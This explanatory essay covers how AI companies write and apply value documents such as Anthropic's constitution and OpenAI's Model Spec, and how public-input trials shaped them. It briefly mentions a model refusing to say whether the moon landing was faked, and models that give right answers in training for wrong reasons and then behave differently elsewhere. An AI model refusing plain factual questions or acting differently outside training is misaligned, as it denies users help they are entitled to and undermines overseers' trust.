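AI companies keep much of their training secret, but some publish the rules they want their models to follow. These documents are developers' most open attempts to choose a model's values. Anthropic and OpenAI have also run trials in which members of the public helped write or revise such rules.

### From a written rule to a model's behaviour

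A written rule has no effect on a model until the company uses it. One rule from the trial that Anthropic took part in is "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible". To apply it, the company can have one model write two answers to a question about immigration and a grading model pick the answer that fits the rule better. These choices can then replace human raters' choices in training a reward model. The company can also use the rule to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning.

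The grading model has to interpret the rule, and a word like "objective" can be read in many ways. If the grading model rates arguments for immigration as more objective than arguments against it, training will pass that judgement on to the finished model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Different readings of this rule could lead to different rankings of the same answers.

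OpenAI explains that its Model Spec includes sample answers to help models and people apply its rules consistently. In one sample, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides the plan, while the rejected one starts by raising ethical questions. Someone who thinks chatbots should discourage the sale of cigarettes might prefer the second answer, so the choice of examples also reflects values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many examples in the October 2026 version have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases.

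Training on a document can leave clear traces of it in the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. The text wasn't in the system prompt, and Amanda Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. But a model can recite a rule without obeying it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows individual principles in its constitution.

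OpenAI has since released test scenarios meant to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. The company reports that newer models comply better than older ones, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by recent rules. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what current models do, so it expects some gap. Other failures are unintended. For example, a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

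### Two companies' rules

Anthropic published the current version of its constitution in January 2026. Askell and Carlsmith wrote it with co-authors including Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky, and they thank external reviewers without naming them. The constitution doesn't fully fit some models Anthropic builds for specialised uses.

Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, describes a shift from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, with a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic hopes that AI's creators can help it embody what Askell and Carlsmith call "the best in humanity". This aim differs from matching the median human, and it requires someone to judge what is best.

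Under the constitution, Claude should by default act within basic norms that most people accept, such as those against lying and exploitation, even if its own moral reasoning leads elsewhere. On disputed political questions, it should generally offer balanced information and not volunteer its opinions. The constitution therefore combines the company's idea of good character with widely shared norms and near-neutrality on politics.

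OpenAI puts more emphasis on what the user wants. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz thinks the new version is similar in substance to the old one. The new version still consists mainly of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character. OpenAI also removed passages telling the model to love humanity and be curious, as part of what it called retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style.

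OpenAI had already explained in March why it doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. The company said that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The new Spec applies the same thinking to individual users. If someone might later regret sending an angry email, the model can say so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's proposal to act on people's extrapolated wishes. If Fred asked for box A, a model following the Spec would tell him that the diamond was in box B and let him choose.

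Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should approach contested questions objectively unless a user explicitly instructs it to take a side. OpenAI has also promised never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT have no political bias in any direction.

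OpenAI doesn't seem to have fully met that goal. It already had a rule in favour of objectivity when GPT-5.5 gave mostly left-leaning answers in the *Washington Post*'s test, though the company disputes that result. Written rules are therefore better evidence of what a company wants, or wants people to think it wants, than of how its models behave.

Deferring to users doesn't remove the company's judgement either, since OpenAI still sets the boundaries, as Newsroom America reports. OpenAI said in March that one of the three goals in the Spec's preamble is to maintain the company's licence to operate. Some rules may therefore reflect what regulators and the public will tolerate more than what OpenAI's staff believe.

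Other developers have begun to publish similar documents, including Microsoft in September 2026. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on how to write them.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Huang, Liao and colleagues trained what they believe was the first language model to use principles collected from the public (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults representative of the population in age, gender, income and geography. They left out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because including them had led to poor data in a pilot.

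Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers provided 21 statements to start, seven of which drew on the constitution Anthropic used at the time. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. The group contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or incomprehensible statements, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do so. Some current models can send emails and use other software, so a repeat of the trial might have to put that statement to a vote.

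To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used an algorithm that sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. One group was nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement s received a score for how well both groups liked it:

score(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Here P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees. The researchers took statements in order of score, highest first, until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This produced a cut-off of 0.723, which fewer than half of the statements reached. Some invented examples show how demanding this cut-off is.

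| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 90% | 0.76 | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | No |
| 100% | 50% | 82% | 0.50 | No |
| 100% | 0% | 65% | 0.00 | No |

The scoring doesn't let a majority impose a principle that the smaller group rejects, so the process is stricter than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests in describing it as a kind of majority rule. The drawback is that the constitution omits ideas that divide the groups, so this method can't find the median answer to a contested question. Those are the questions on which it matters most whose values a model has.

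Most statements were not very contested. The researchers measured division on a scale from 0, when everybody votes the same way, to 1, when votes split evenly between agreement and disagreement. The median statement scored 0.25, which would mean a split of about 88% to 12% if nobody passed. People may have agreed so much because the statements were general. Almost anyone can support honesty and kindness, but the researchers didn't ask which should take priority when an honest answer would be unkind. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts.

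### How the two models differed

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended more than Anthropic's to describe what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the pre-training text and the human feedback on helpfulness. Any consistent difference between the models should come from the constitutions, so the trial is much better evidence of what written principles can do than a comparison between two companies' products.

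The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a bias test. The drop was relatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

The researchers tested the models' politics with the opinion questions compiled by Santurkar and colleagues. Neither constitution brought its model closer to liberals or conservatives in particular, but the answers of the model trained on the public's principles were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because that model declined to give an opinion more often, as its principles about impartiality encouraged it to do.

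Public input into the rules therefore made the model's questionnaire answers less like the public's. This isn't necessarily a failure, because participants had said how an AI should behave, which is different from asking it to hold their opinions. The people surveyed by Kirk and colleagues also gave accuracy a much higher priority than alignment with their own values. If most people want an impartial chatbot, a model with the median person's political views would go against their wishes.

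The public's model was more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. When a user complained about a shopper with too many items in the express checkout line, it suggested assuming good intentions, and the other model said judging the shopper wouldn't be constructive. Two of the researchers had written prompts to bring out differences, so these examples probably exaggerate how much the models would differ in ordinary use.

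The raters who compared the models were paid workers recruited through Surge AI, a data-labelling platform. Their judgements don't show whether the people who wrote the principles would have recognised their own wishes in the result.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and in August it published a larger account of its work on public input. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan, with about a third in the United States. They all had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

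Each participant saw five to 20 invented requests and ranked four possible replies to each, without reading the Model Spec. The requests covered subjects where people's values might lead them to want different answers. OpenAI designed three of the four replies to cover a range of realistic opinions about how best to answer, which partly avoids the problem Zhang and colleagues found when raters see only similar answers.

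The company then gave the same replies to a version of GPT-5 and told it to rank them according to the Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure doesn't show that the public endorses the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Its rankings might therefore have matched people's nearly as often without the Spec. OpenAI could measure the Spec's contribution by having the same model rank the replies without it, or with another company's rules.

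OpenAI looked for possible changes to the Spec in two ways. A researcher read the participants' responses and proposed revisions, while an AI proposed its own and checked whether they improved agreement with the rankings. The researcher recognised that participants would want models to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the AI missed this preference. However, the researcher's approach would be harder to use with a much larger group because a person can read only so many responses.

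OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned products and practical limits. OpenAI was less likely to change the rules with the most authority, which customers and users can't override, so participants had the least influence over those rules.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the study, describes three of the decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write persuasive political material about any politician or party for a broad audience, as long as it doesn't manipulate a person or group by exploiting their characteristics. Many participants also wanted political material tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

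### Asking people for their reasons

In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers returned to the same participants' responses in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), this time studying the criteria that participants had used to judge replies to each request. Participants had rated some ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

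The criteria often conflicted. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal, the ratings favoured both leaving out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it and including Islamic context to explain the practice. The researchers used language models and human review to reduce each set to no more than four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict. The shorter list for polygyny left out both criteria about religion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

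Another list, for a parent who asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", shows why that warning matters. Under the short list, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions but should also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would see the second criterion as an opinion. It would also be unlikely to win majority support in some of the countries where surveys find widespread disapproval of homosexuality. English-speaking volunteers can't represent the whole population of their countries, let alone the world.

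The researchers tested whether the criteria predicted people's preferences, using new replies to 140 of the requests. The raters were 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result was similar among the new raters, so the criteria didn't just capture the quirks of the people who wrote them.

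The criteria predicted the group's average ranking better, matching it on about three quarters of the comparisons. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. A model trained on these criteria might therefore suit the group fairly well but still give many people the answer they liked less.

The same method can also show where a model departs from the group's wishes. The researchers scored five GPT-5 models, which typically met about two of the four criteria on each short list. A low score doesn't always mean the model is at fault, because a criterion may conflict with a safety rule or reflect a prejudice common among the participants.

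When OpenAI released the new Model Spec in October 2026, it asked the public where they disagreed with it. An open invitation lets more people take part, but those who respond probably have stronger opinions or more interest in AI than the average user.

### Who had the final say

In both trials, researchers chose the questions, the participants and the method for combining their views. Somebody has to make some of these choices, such as who counts as the public and what to ask. Huang and colleagues published their decisions and the votes, so others can check whether a different cut-off would have produced a different constitution.

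The trials differed in how much power participants had over the outcome. Huang and colleagues used a formula to choose most of the content, but they were training a research model. More was at stake in OpenAI's trial, because the company was revising the rules for its commercial models, but its staff could reject a popular proposal.

OpenAI's decision on tailored political messages shows why a company might want to keep that power. Participants judged one conversation at a time. Helping one person write a message to an undecided neighbour seems harmless, but a campaign could use the same ability to target millions of voters individually. People who study manipulation are more likely to foresee this than a participant ranking four replies. Experts may also know whether a model can reliably tell an adult from a child, which affects how safe it is to allow erotica. An expert's decision could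 therefore serve people's own goals better than their survey answers would.

However, experts on a rule's consequences have no special authority on how much those consequences matter. They can estimate how many children would get past an age check, but the public has as much right as they do to decide what risk is acceptable in return for adults' freedom. OpenAI itself argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine the right trade-offs between values. The experts in this case also worked for the company or advised it, and it has its own interests to protect. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who work on AI can have different priorities from the public even when trying to be responsible.

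*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public set the goals and experts write rules to achieve them. This works best when people agree on the goal and the difficulty is technical, as with helping someone in a mental health crisis. It is less useful when people disagree about the rule itself. A goal such as "protect democracy" could justify either banning tailored political messages or allowing them so that small campaigns can compete with rich ones.

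Companies could also give people expert advice before asking them to decide, as citizens' assemblies do on public policy. In these assemblies, a group of ordinary people hears evidence, discusses it and then makes recommendations. OpenAI could have explained the risk of mass political targeting to its participants and asked them again. It didn't check its final proposals with them, which it acknowledges as a limitation, so it is unclear whether the company overruled their considered views or only their first reactions.
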